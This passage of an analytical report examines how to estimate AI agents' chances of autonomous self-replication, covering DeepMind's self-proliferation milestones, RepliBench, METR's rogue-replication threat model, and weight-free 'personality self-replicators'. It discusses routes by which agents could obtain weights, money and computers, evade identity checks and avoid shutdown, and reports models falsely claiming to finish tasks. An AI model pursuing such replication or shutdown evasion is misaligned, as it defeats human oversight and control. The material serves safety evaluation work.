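Within long runs, however, average step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal takes this as evidence of a rising hazard rate, which is the chance of failing given no failure so far. The drop doesn't quite establish that, because the averages include runs that had already gone wrong. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it, so average accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first error never changed.

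The hidden-chain results are better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B completed 87% of eight-link chains. At a constant hazard rate, it would have completed about 76% of sixteen-link chains, which is like passing eight links twice, but it completed 13%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where a constant rate would give 45%. The published rates are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. The results also agree with the running-sum test, in which accuracy fell as the input grew longer and filled with mistakes.

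Mittal's projections to longer tasks are less reliable. They give 42% success over eight steps from an average step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2%. Averaging separate projections for each model and task could produce a figure like 42%, because a few very reliable combinations would dominate the average, but Mittal describes a different calculation.

The evidence so far does not support a single hazard rate for AI agents. The rate can rise within one kind of task while an average over many kinds appears to fall. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

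### Recovery from errors

The half-life model does not separately account for mistakes that an agent makes and then corrects, though such corrections matter a great deal in practice. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth of time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

Wang and colleagues describe a simple model of recovery with three states. A run is clean if it contains no active error, contaminated if it contains an error the agent could still correct, and failed if the damage is irreversible. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated.

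A contaminated run can leave that state only by recovering or failing, so the chance that a given error ends in failure is b / (r + b). Repeated tries work the same way, except that the two possible outcomes are success and terminal failure. Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 3% and b = 5%, which they did not estimate from real agents. The table extends their calculation to more recovery rates.

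| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Chance that an error ends in failure | Runs not failed after 100 steps | Eventual half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11% | 23 steps |
| 5% | 50% | 31% | 54 steps |
| 25% | 17% | 64% | 150 steps |
| 50% | 9% | 77% | 266 steps |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, but the half-life is more than ten times as long in the last row as in the first. The hazard rate starts at zero, because a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail, and then rises to a constant level. An agent can therefore make frequent mistakes and still have a constant hazard rate over most of a long task. That rate may reflect the agent's ability to correct mistakes more than its ability to avoid them.

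Real agents often recover badly from errors. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a coding agent based on GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits, but with only 57.2% after one edit had failed. The failed edits may have been harder to begin with. Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in 35 of them. In another 56, the agent would have repeated the mistake because the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping. Khanal and colleagues tried a harness that gave agents a memory of earlier events, but it didn't improve results on long tasks for any of their ten models.

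The three-state model omits the direct path from clean to failed that some real tasks have. For example, someone might shut down a system that has made no mistakes, and better error recovery would not lower that risk.

### What a time horizon leaves out

An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of such tasks, so with six tries at each it could succeed at least once on only about two thirds of them. With an even chance on every task, that figure would be 98%. GPT-4o's results were similarly uneven on an earlier benchmark of customer-service tasks, cited by Khanal and colleagues. It completed 61% of the tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight of eight attempts. With the same 61% chance on every task, it would have completed only 2% on all eight.

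The average also depends on which tasks METR includes. Most are software tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of economically valuable work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. For its November 2026 report, METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

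Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already very large. Naam compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models with data on work inside OpenAI and Google, where the ratios imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI capability instead of using a METR measurement. METR's own findings on messy work would suggest a gap in the same direction.

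A time horizon does not identify steps that the agent cannot do at all, which is the more serious omission for a conjunctive task. Such a step may take a person little time. Someone with the right documents can pass an identity check in ten minutes, and the half-life formula gives an agent with a 27-hour horizon a 99.6% chance of completing a ten-minute task. But the agent has no chance of passing if the check requires a document that it doesn't have and cannot get.

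## Estimating success from milestones: Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests

In 2023 and 2024, some researchers tried to estimate an agent's chance of completing particular tasks relevant to autonomous replication, rather than its average success over many tasks. This was difficult because agents failed the hard tasks every time, and repeated failures don't show how close an agent came to succeeding. Google DeepMind therefore tested agents on parts of each task and used the results to calculate their chance of completing the whole task. A later experiment on other tasks, where researchers could also measure the true success rate, found that the calculated figure was usually too low.

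### METR's first tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes an early set of tests by METR, then called ARC Evals. METR gave twelve tasks to four simple agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. At least one agent completed each of four tasks: finding a password in a set of files, finding an organisation's employees on LinkedIn, choosing a target for a bank scam, and counting the dependencies in a codebase. These mostly required finding information. No agent completed any of the other eight, which included installing a language model on a new server and tricking a particular person into giving up login details.

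Still, the researchers thought that a next generation of models, trained with perhaps a hundred times as much effective computing power, might be able to replicate unless tests during training showed otherwise. They also expected that further training of the existing models could produce much better agents, even if nobody aimed that training at replication.

### DeepMind's tasks and milestones

Phuong and colleagues published DeepMind's tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). Self-proliferation is their name for autonomous replication. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a version of the tests available, and its documentation, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, lists ten tasks. The agent must set up an email account, install a language model, install a web agent, create a Bitcoin wallet, track an employee, build a product, obtain a celebrity endorsement,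 make a model run more efficiently, train a small model to imitate a larger one, and implement a research paper.

Each of these tasks requires every one of several steps to succeed, but none covers all of replication. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong described the tests as only roughly linked to the threat and well short of the level that would justify drastic action. Even a perfect estimate for each task would therefore not show how the ten skills combine.

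Even a single task's success rate was hard to estimate. Suppose a task has two milestones and an agent passes each one time in 20, so it completes the task one time in 400. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes. About 95 of them would fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If the researchers instead run each milestone 100 times and multiply the two success rates, the variance of the estimate is about a tenth as large. The total work is similar, because each run covers only part of the task.

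DeepMind divided its ten tasks into 45 milestones. For each milestone, the researchers set up the files and accounts as if the earlier milestones were complete, then ran the agent ten times from that state. They estimated the agent's chance of completing a task by multiplying its success rates on that task's milestones.

With only ten runs per milestone, dividing successes by runs would often give a success rate of zero, and a single zero makes the product of the milestone rates zero. Phuong and colleagues avoided this by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the test. If an agent then fails all ten runs, the mean estimate of its success rate is one in twelve. They also calculated an upper limit for the success rate on the whole task, with a 97.5% probability that the true rate lies below it.

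### Help from an expert

If an agent failed all ten runs at a milestone, the researchers had an expert guide it through. At each step, the agent proposed 16 actions, and software ranked them by the probability the model assigned them. The expert read down the list and picked the first action that would make progress, and the agent carried it out.

The researchers measured this help in bits. Choosing the action in position i on the list counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 8.1 for the sixteenth. The total is lower for an agent whose preferred actions are usually good ones. The bits also give an estimate of the agent's chance of succeeding without help, since each bit halves the probability. Each choice multiplies the estimate by 1 / (i(i + 1)), so choosing the first action halves it.

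When expert selection failed too, the researchers used the probability the model assigned to a human's solution. Phuong hoped the combined number of bits would fall smoothly as models improved, so DeepMind could plot it over time and predict when a model would first succeed.

### The results and what has overtaken them

Google published results for three of its models in *Gemma 2* (2024), its report on the last of them.

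| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with success on every milestone | Milestones passed | Expert help needed for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |

No model completed any task from start to finish, so end-to-end success rates could not show whether one model was better than another, but milestone pass rates could. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 56% of the milestones, compared with 36% for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Gemini 1.5 Pro also passed every milestone of two tasks without completing either task end to end. This could be explained if one success in ten runs was enough to count a milestone as passed, as the rule for bringing in an expert suggests. An agent that passes each of three milestones one time in ten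 would complete all three in a row one time in a thousand.

The newer Gemini model was only 15% closer to success, measured by the expert help it needed. Its total of 11,046 bits, taken literally, implies about a 1 in 10^3325 chance of completing all ten tasks unaided. That probability has no practical meaning, but a fall in the total number of bits can still indicate progress.

Even the milestone scores depended on how hard the researchers worked to draw out the models' abilities. Phuong reported that a few weeks of this work raised scores across DeepMind's dangerous-capability tests by roughly another 30%.

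All three models are now more than two years old, so their results don't describe current systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success rates on the institute's own simplified self-replication tests rising from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute still considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Google's report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers four areas of risk, but not self-proliferation. Success is still hard to estimate for any dangerous task that models can't yet complete from end to end.

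### Comparing the estimates with true success rates

DeepMind could not check its estimates because the true success rates were too low to measure. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tried the same methods on easier tasks, where they could compare the estimates with measured success rates. They chose ten tasks in which each part depended on the one before, such as finding a route through folders of puzzles or fixing a program and using its output in a calculation. Each task had between two and eight milestones. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times separately.

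The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. The table shows five of the ten tasks.

| Task | True success, final answer only | True success, every milestone in order | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of milestone estimate | Expert-selection estimate |
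|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a script | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 29% | 27% | 25% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Folder puzzles | 79% | 46% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Freon volumes | 91% | 58% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

The milestone method worked well under strict grading. Across all ten tasks, the estimated success rates averaged 44% and the true rates averaged 46%. Only the true rate for editing a script fell outside its estimate's range of uncertainty.

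Under outcome grading, the true success rate averaged 58%, and the milestone estimate was too low on every task. On seven of the ten tasks, the true rate was above the upper limit, which should rarely happen. Exceeding the limit is the more serious failure for a safety test, because developers would use that limit to argue that a model is very unlikely to succeed.

Most of the error came from successful runs that did not follow the prescribed milestones. Requiring every milestone lowered the average true rate by 12 points, while estimating that stricter rate from separate runs lowered it by only about two more. In the freon task, 33 of 100 runs reached the right final answer without completing every milestone.

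Agents could do this by completing milestones in a different order or by guessing to skip one. One agent solved a problem in marathons per hour when the milestone was in kilometres per hour. Others did the work but failed to submit it properly, so part of the gap comes from the grading rather than from a different way of solving the task. Højmark and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a natural order, and expected the bias to be worse in open-ended work. In DeepMind's product-building task, for example, an agent could install software before signing up to an online service, even though the milestones put signing up first.

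Expert selection did far worse. Its average estimate was 3% on tasks that the agents completed 58% of the time, and the estimates had little relation to how hard the tasks were. Each task had only three guided runs, but more runs would not have solved the problem, because the formula at least halves the estimate at every step, however easy the step is.

In the repeated doubling task, the agent submits the number 1, then keeps doubling it and submitting the result until it has passed eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but expert selection gave an estimate of 0.4%, or 1 in 256, the result of choosing the first action on the list eight times in a row. Adding trivial steps to an easy task can therefore give it as many bits as a hard one. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues argue that no general formula can turn bits into a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

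### How prepared starts bias the product

For most of their milestone tests, Højmark and colleagues started the agent from its own earlier successful runs. DeepMind used states that people had prepared, which is another possible source of error. The script-editing task gives an idea of how large that error could be. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor-quality work, and the agent almost never passed the second milestone when it continued from those runs. When Højmark's team replaced that work with a human-written solution, the estimate for the whole task rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, which implies that the agent passed the second milestone about 55% of the time. The true rate under strict grading was 1%, although this comes from a single success in 100 runs.

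An invented example shows how such errors arise. Suppose an agent starts a task with two milestones 100 times and passes the first in 50 runs. In 25 of those runs it leaves no mistakes and has an 80% chance of passing the second milestone. In the other 25 it leaves an unnoticed mistake that lowers this chance to 20%. On average, 20 runs from the first group and five from the second complete the task, so the end-to-end success rate is 25%.

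A researcher who prepares a clean state for the second milestone will measure an 80% success rate on it. Multiplying the milestone rates then gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, which is 1.6 times the true rate. If the same error occurred at each of four prepared starts in a longer task, the product would be 6.6 times the true rate.

A prepared state can also make a milestone harder. The expert may have used unfamiliar tools, or left out notes that the agent would have written for itself. If the agent passes the second milestone only 30% of the time from such a state, the product is 15%, which underestimates its chance of completing both milestones on its own.

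If 20 of the 50 runs that fail the first milestone still reach the goal by another route, the true success rate rises to 45%. The milestone estimate does not change, because it covers only one route.

| Conditions | Milestone estimate | True success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start hides the agent's own mistakes | 40% | 25% |
| Agent finds the expert's work hard to continue | 15% | 25% |
| Accurate starting states, but an alternative route exists | 25% | 45% |
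| Clean start and an alternative route | 40% | 45% |

In the last row, two large errors nearly cancel, so the estimate looks accurate only by luck. Without some full runs for comparison, a researcher can't tell which of these situations applies. Comparing the estimate with full runs on an easier version of the task would help, but only if the errors stayed similar as the task got harder.

### What a row of failures can rule out

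Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones in DeepMind's paper-implementation task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Phuong and colleagues used these 40 failures to calculate an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run. Under the same statistical assumptions, 40 failed attempts at the whole task would give an upper limit of 8.6%, more than 200 times as high.

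The much stronger conclusion comes from multiplying four uncertain success rates, so it can be badly wrong if the same runs tend to fail at every milestone. For example, if a faulty web browser makes the agent fail every milestone in 92% of runs and the agent passes every milestone in the rest, multiplying the four 8% success rates gives 0.004%, but the true success rate is 8%.

Retries weaken the conclusion further. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make before the same 40 failures no longer showed, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completion was below 1%. They counted each try at a milestone as one attempt and assumed that the agent had no alternative route and would do no better in real use than in the tests. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but only ten if it kept each milestone it had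 passed. If an installation fails, an agent that can return to the server it has already rented keeps at least some of its progress, so the limit of ten may be closer to the truth for that part of replication.

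## Testing the parts of replication: RepliBench

Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests sampled some of the skills that replication might require. The UK AI Security Institute designed *RepliBench*, a component benchmark released in April 2025, to cover those skills more completely. We again face the problem of estimating the chance of full replication from scores on its parts.

### Four areas and 20 task families

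The Institute's researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace a machine's failure back to the parts that could cause it. They put autonomous replication at the top of the tree, worked out which abilities an AI agent would need, and kept dividing those abilities until each was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of related tasks in four areas. The Institute's announcement gives the number of tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

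| Area | What the agent must do | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto computers | Install and start itself on new machines | Create copies across a network that can themselves do the same task |
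| Persistence | Keep its access to those machines and avoid human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

All the tests ran in an isolated environment. Where possible, the researchers simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. They also simulated the people whom agents asked for money.

### Results in 2025

The researchers tested seven models and gave their main results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. It scored above 50% on the hardest task variants in nine families.

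Models did best at obtaining computing power. They could use cloud providers' websites, choose machines of a suitable size and handle cryptocurrency payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but completely failed the simulated know-your-customer (KYC) identity check. They also struggled to set up durable copies from scratch and to get model weights past the more realistic defences. The AI Security Institute expected later models to do much better on the identity check.

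Some failures had little to do with skill. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, stopped early, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. A model without these behaviors could score higher with the same abilities.

The rise from 5% to 60% in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 families. It measures the average success rate of single attempts, so it is not comparable with the pass@10 scores. In summer 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at replicating onto new machines and keeping access to them. These results are more than a year old, and METR's time horizons have grown many times longer since, so today's best models would probably score higher.

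### From component scores to the whole

A pass@10 of 50% can reflect a much lower success rate on a single try. If every try is equally likely to succeed, a 6.7% chance per try is enough to reach it. An agent that always completes half of the tasks in a family and never completes the others would get the same score, but its average success rate on a single try would be 50%.

The difference matters most for steps that allow only one try. Suppose an agent has a 6.7% chance of success per try, and one failure in five leads someone to shut it down. Its chance of succeeding within ten tries is then 25%, compared with 50% if failures never led to a shutdown. If every failure leads to a shutdown, the chance is 6.7%. Pass@10 is therefore a reasonable measure for installing software but a poor one for staying undetected. Even when an agent can retry safely, it must recognise which try worked, whereas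 in a benchmark the researchers' scoring does this.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success in each of the four areas on a single try. By the limits given earlier, its chance of succeeding in all four could be anywhere from zero to 50%. If the areas were independent, it would be 6.25%. Pass@10 scores of 50% could also come from a 6.7% chance in each area on a single try. The chance of succeeding in all four would then be about 1 in 50,000, again assuming independence.

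The 60% average in the *Trends Report* is consistent with a similarly wide range of success rates on a task that requires all 11 families. An agent that scored 94% on seven families and zero on the other four would average 60% but could never complete such a task. An agent that scored 60% on every family would complete it 0.4% of the time if the steps were independent, and up to 60% of the time if its failures all occurred in the same runs.

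Not all of RepliBench's task families are required steps, however. An agent needs only one way to get computing power, so failing an identity check blocks only the routes that include one. This weakens the AI Security Institute's argument that models that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate, at least under its own model of what replication involves. The argument holds only if every failed task is necessary.

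According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a perfect score on RepliBench would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to spontaneously.

### Parts and wholes in travel planning

In ordinary agent work, success on the parts of a task can far exceed success on the whole. In TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, an agent plans a trip of several days. A plan passes only if it meets every common-sense constraint, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and every hard constraint, such as the traveller's budget. *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review by Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), reports that GPT-4 originally passed 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often.

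Newer systems do much better, but the gap remains in some of them. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a system built on an 8-billion-parameter model. It met 95.6% of the common-sense constraints on the benchmark's validation set, but only 52.8% of its plans passed. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a 91.1% pass rate for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a trip-planning harness. The table compares the two systems with the limits and with the product of their scores.

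| System | Plans meeting all common-sense constraints | Plans meeting all hard constraints | Possible range for whole plans | If independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMAP-Travel | 73.6% | 63.3% | 37–63% | 47% | 52.8% |
| TriFlow | 95.0% | 96.1% | 91–95% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

More of HiMAP-Travel's plans passed than multiplying its scores on the two types of constraint would predict, because plans that broke one type were more likely to break the other. None of TriFlow's plans broke both types, so its pass rate was as low as its two scores allowed. But those scores were so close to 100% that the pass rate could not have been much higher.

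Component scores can rank two models in the wrong order. In *DeepPlanning*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write minute-by-minute itineraries. They scored each itinerary on eight aspects of common sense, such as whether the timing was feasible and the costs added up, and on whether it met all of the user's personal requirements. An itinerary was correct only if it passed all nine checks. The table uses March 2026 results from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard.

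| Model | Average across eight common-sense aspects | All personal requirements met | Correct itineraries if independent | Actual correct itineraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 31% | 35.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 24% | 61.5% |

GPT-5.2 had the better component scores, but Claude Opus 4.6 produced far more correct itineraries because its failures were concentrated in a minority of them, while GPT-5.2's were spread across most. The scores imply that an incorrect itinerary failed on an average of 3.4 of the nine counts for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.7 for GPT-5.2. The independent estimates for both models assume that the eight aspects were equally difficult. If they weren't, the estimates would be even lower.

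The overall success rate can also change much faster than the component scores. On the same benchmark, *HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) improved an agent's harness without changing the underlying model. The agent's combined component score for travel rose from 76 to 88, while its share of correct itineraries rose from 25% to 64%.

In other cases, one hard requirement largely determines the overall success rate. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.6 avoided invented details in 94.9% of travel tasks and produced a physically possible schedule in 86.3%, but satisfied all of the traveller's needs in only 50.7%. It got everything right in 46.2% of the tasks that had a solution, close to the most its lowest score allowed. Most of the failures came from needs that the traveller had not stated, such as facilities for a child. GPT-5.6 missed these in 53.7% of the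 tasks where they applied, and failed no other requirement in more than 13.3%.

The same gap appears in healthcare administration. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of the subtasks but only 51.9% of the whole tasks. Many failures are near misses. In *FACET* (2026), which tests agents on command-line work, 21% of completed runs passed every check, and 54% of the rest failed only one or two.

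### What separate tests leave out

These benchmarks score different parts of the same piece of work, whereas RepliBench tests each skill in a separate run. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They divided an analysis of fruit-fly behaviour into seven stages and had coding agents attempt each stage alone, then all seven in sequence, with three trials of each.

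No agent could do the first stage, tracking the flies in a video, even on its own. Claude Opus 4.6 reliably passed the last stage, a statistical comparison, when it attempted that stage alone, but never when it had to work through the whole sequence. When the researchers replaced its faulty tracking data with correct data, it still failed the last stage in all three trials. When they supplied correct inputs from every earlier stage, it passed in two of the three. Correcting the tracking data was not enough because other stages had also gone wrong.

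The agents did worse on some of those other stages in the full sequence, even though the researchers scored them independently of earlier results. The agents seemed to put less effort into each part of a larger job. They trained simpler models, sometimes for less time, and nearly half of the model files required by two of the stages did not follow the specified format. Three trials per agent are too few for precise success rates, but the results show that a stage can become harder within a longer task for reasons other than faulty inputs.

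Faulty inputs alone can cause an agent to fail. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) describes a nine-stage investment task in which GPT-4.1 always followed the client's instructions when each stage received correct inputs, but never did when each stage used the agent's own earlier outputs. The agent had misread the instructions at the start, and when it later monitored the portfolio, it checked it against the misread version and found nothing wrong. This was a single case with an older model, but errors can also go unnoticed until later steps in replication. For example, an agent could copy an incomplete file of weights and discover the problem only after paying for a machine to run it.

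Even correct work can fail when the agent passes it to the next step. In one environment in *SkillHorizon* (2026), agents submitted values that matched the outputs of successful calculations, but the next operation rejected some of them because they broke its rules. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% at the smallest workload to 16.5% at the largest. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (2026) found a similar problem in robots. Those good at placing objects from a prepared start could stall when an earlier action had left the objects or the gripper in an awkward position.

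Separate tests also leave out defenders who respond to what an agent has already done. Each benchmark task starts afresh, so a clumsy attempt to open an account doesn't affect the agent's chance of keeping a copy running. A real cloud provider might watch that account more closely. UK AISI points out that in the real world the agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without being detected.

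A simulated obstacle can be easier or harder than the real one. RepliBench used a simple identity check, while a real bank may have staff and records that help it catch a false identity. But a simulation can also reject an identity that a particular provider would accept. Complete failure on the simulated check is good evidence that a model finds that check difficult, but it doesn't prove that the model has no chance of passing any real one.

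Finally, a benchmark can test only the steps its designers thought of, and few would think to test whether an agent avoids shutting itself down. In two of 27 trials with the Claude Code harness, the agents in the fruit-fly study accidentally ended their own sessions because the command they used to stop programs also matched the agent's own process.

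## Payment, identity checks and detection: METR's rogue replication analysis

When a software installation fails, the cause usually stays the same while the agent works on it, so the agent can find a missing file, for example, and carry on. Banks and cloud providers are harder to deal with because they care who their customers are. They lose money on fraudulent payments and can tighten their checks after losses.

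The strongest version of the weakest-link argument against autonomous replication starts from this difference. However good an agent is at software, it still needs someone to pay it, a seller to accept it as a customer, and the people who control its computers to leave it running. Better programming does little to secure any of these, so the agent's chance of replicating can be no higher than its chance of securing the hardest one.

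METR's 2024 threat model for rogue replication follows an agent through three stages: earning income, acquiring computing power and resisting shutdown. METR had already explained in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* why it did not require a system to steal its own weights. It wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had leaked or been stolen. Obtaining the weights is no obstacle for a model that anyone can download, so the argument has to rest on the other stages.

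### Income

A copy has to bring in at least as much as it costs to run, unless it starts with money. Starting money can postpone the need for income, but it can't pay for growth. If a copy costs $50 a day to run, $5,000 would keep one copy running for 100 days without income, but ten copies for only ten days.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in any of four runs when given $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as it could, according to a video about METR's findings (Wiblin, 2026). By the statistical method that Google DeepMind used for its milestones, four failures are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 52%. Four days is also a short time to start a business.

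*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is almost the same as acquiring resources in general, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. That helps an agent use money it already has, but doesn't help it earn any. Some early replication tests required a model to set up a Bitcoin wallet, which it could do without owning any bitcoin.

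Commercial agents can already operate a checkout page and buy things through accounts their users connect, but the user has already opened the account, passed any identity check and supplied the money. The user can also notice an odd charge and cancel the card. An agent acting without permission would have to keep using the account despite that risk, or find a way to pay without it. Its success rate on authorised purchases is therefore weak evidence of whether it could pay for computers that nobody agreed to buy.

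Failing to earn money often does an agent no harm, since it can look for another buyer. Crime may pay better, and METR's 2023 definition counts cybercrime as a source of income, but victims complain and investigators trace payments. Suppose honest work gives an agent a 10% chance of covering its costs and a 2% daily risk of being shut down, while fraud gives it a 40% chance and a 5% daily risk. The agent then has a 1.6% chance of both covering its costs and lasting 90 days with honest work, and a 0.4% chance with fraud. A component benchmark for income would rate fraud higher because it would leave out the risk of shutdown.

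### Becoming a customer

An agent with money must still find someone who will sell it computing power. The models in RepliBench's 2025 tests completely failed the simulated identity check, but real sellers have different requirements, and the agent needs only one to accept it. The risk of detection depends on how much computing power the agent tries to rent. A small purchase looks like thousands of others, while an attempt to rent a large share of a provider's best chips would probably lead its staff to ask questions. Strict controls might therefore keep rogue agents from using most of the world's computing power but still leave a few copies running.

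The amount an agent needs may also fall. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) acknowledges that an agent acting on its own initiative faces barriers that one deployed by a person does not, but argues that those barriers are not fixed. Small downloadable models are improving quickly. A capable system might also switch to another model, find a more efficient way to run its own, or use distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Each of these would increase the number of computers that could run it. Switching models or using distillation would also change what counts as replication, because the system would be continuing its project through a different model without copying itself.

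### Alternative routes

The main reply to the weakest-link argument is that an agent blocked on one route may be able to take another. If the routes fail independently, the chance that at least one works is one minus the product of their chances of failure. With three routes that each work 20% of the time, that chance is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 49%. With ten such routes, it is 89%.

Having several ways to complete a step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole chain. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of securing an income, a 20% chance of obtaining computers and a 16% chance of then avoiding shutdown for 90 days. If these are independent, its chance of doing all three is 0.65%. With three independent routes to income and three to computers, each with a 20% chance of success, the overall chance rises to 3.9%, about six times as high. Adding more routes cannot raise it above 16%,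 because they do nothing to prevent a shutdown.

The routes may not be independent, however. Two banks that apply similar rules separately may make different mistakes, but two banks that share a list of rejected identities will turn away the same customer. Let s be the chance of getting past a defence that all three routes share, and r the chance of completing the rest of any one route. If the shared defence accepts or rejects the agent once for all three routes, the chance that at least one works is

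s × (1 − (1 − r)^3).

Every route in the table below works 20% of the time when the agent tries it alone.

| Chance of passing the shared defence (s) | Chance of completing the rest of a route (r) | Chance that at least one of three routes works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no shared defence) | 20% | 49% |
| 50% | 40% | 39% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the second and third routes add nothing. In the row above it, even a hundred routes would leave the agent's chance at 25%. Testing each route separately would give 20% every time, so you could not tell which row applied.

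The agent must also survive a failure on one route to try the next. If half of all failures left the agent unable to try again, three otherwise independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success, would give it a 31% chance overall instead of 49%.

Some alternative routes remove steps. An agent that ran on compromised machines, for example, would not need to pay for them or pass as a customer. Another route would not require copying the model.

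### Agents that copy their files but not their weights

Some agents consist of a few text files and a freely available program, such as the popular OpenClaw, that sends requests to a language model. The files contain the agent's instructions, its personality and notes on what it has done. For an OpenClaw agent, they can total only about 50 kilobytes. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, which is 20 million times as much.

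Such an agent could spread by copying its files to another server and starting the program there, while the model stayed on its provider's computers. Researchers call these agents personality self-replicators. They do not need to obtain weights or specialised chips, so they could appear before models can carry out full autonomous replication. They would still need a server and some way to pay for the model's answers, although free services or a careless user's account might cover both for a while.

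If obtaining the weights had a 10% chance of success, removing that step would make the whole chain ten times as likely to succeed, other things being equal. But the agent would then depend on the model's provider, who can refuse its requests. An additional 2.5% daily risk of losing access to the model would cancel the gain over 90 days.

Many such agents would rely on the same few providers, so a provider that learned to recognise their requests could cut off many of them at once. Those requests might be hard to pick out among the enormous number of ordinary ones, particularly if the agents did nothing obviously harmful. The agents could also escape the provider's control by moving to a downloadable model on a rented or privately owned machine, but they would need better hardware, and the best downloadable models are still some months behind the best commercial ones.

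Personality self-replicators would probably do less damage than a powerful model that had escaped with its weights. They are more like computer viruses, which can be expensive to remove but don't threaten civilisation.

### Detection as a risk that returns every day

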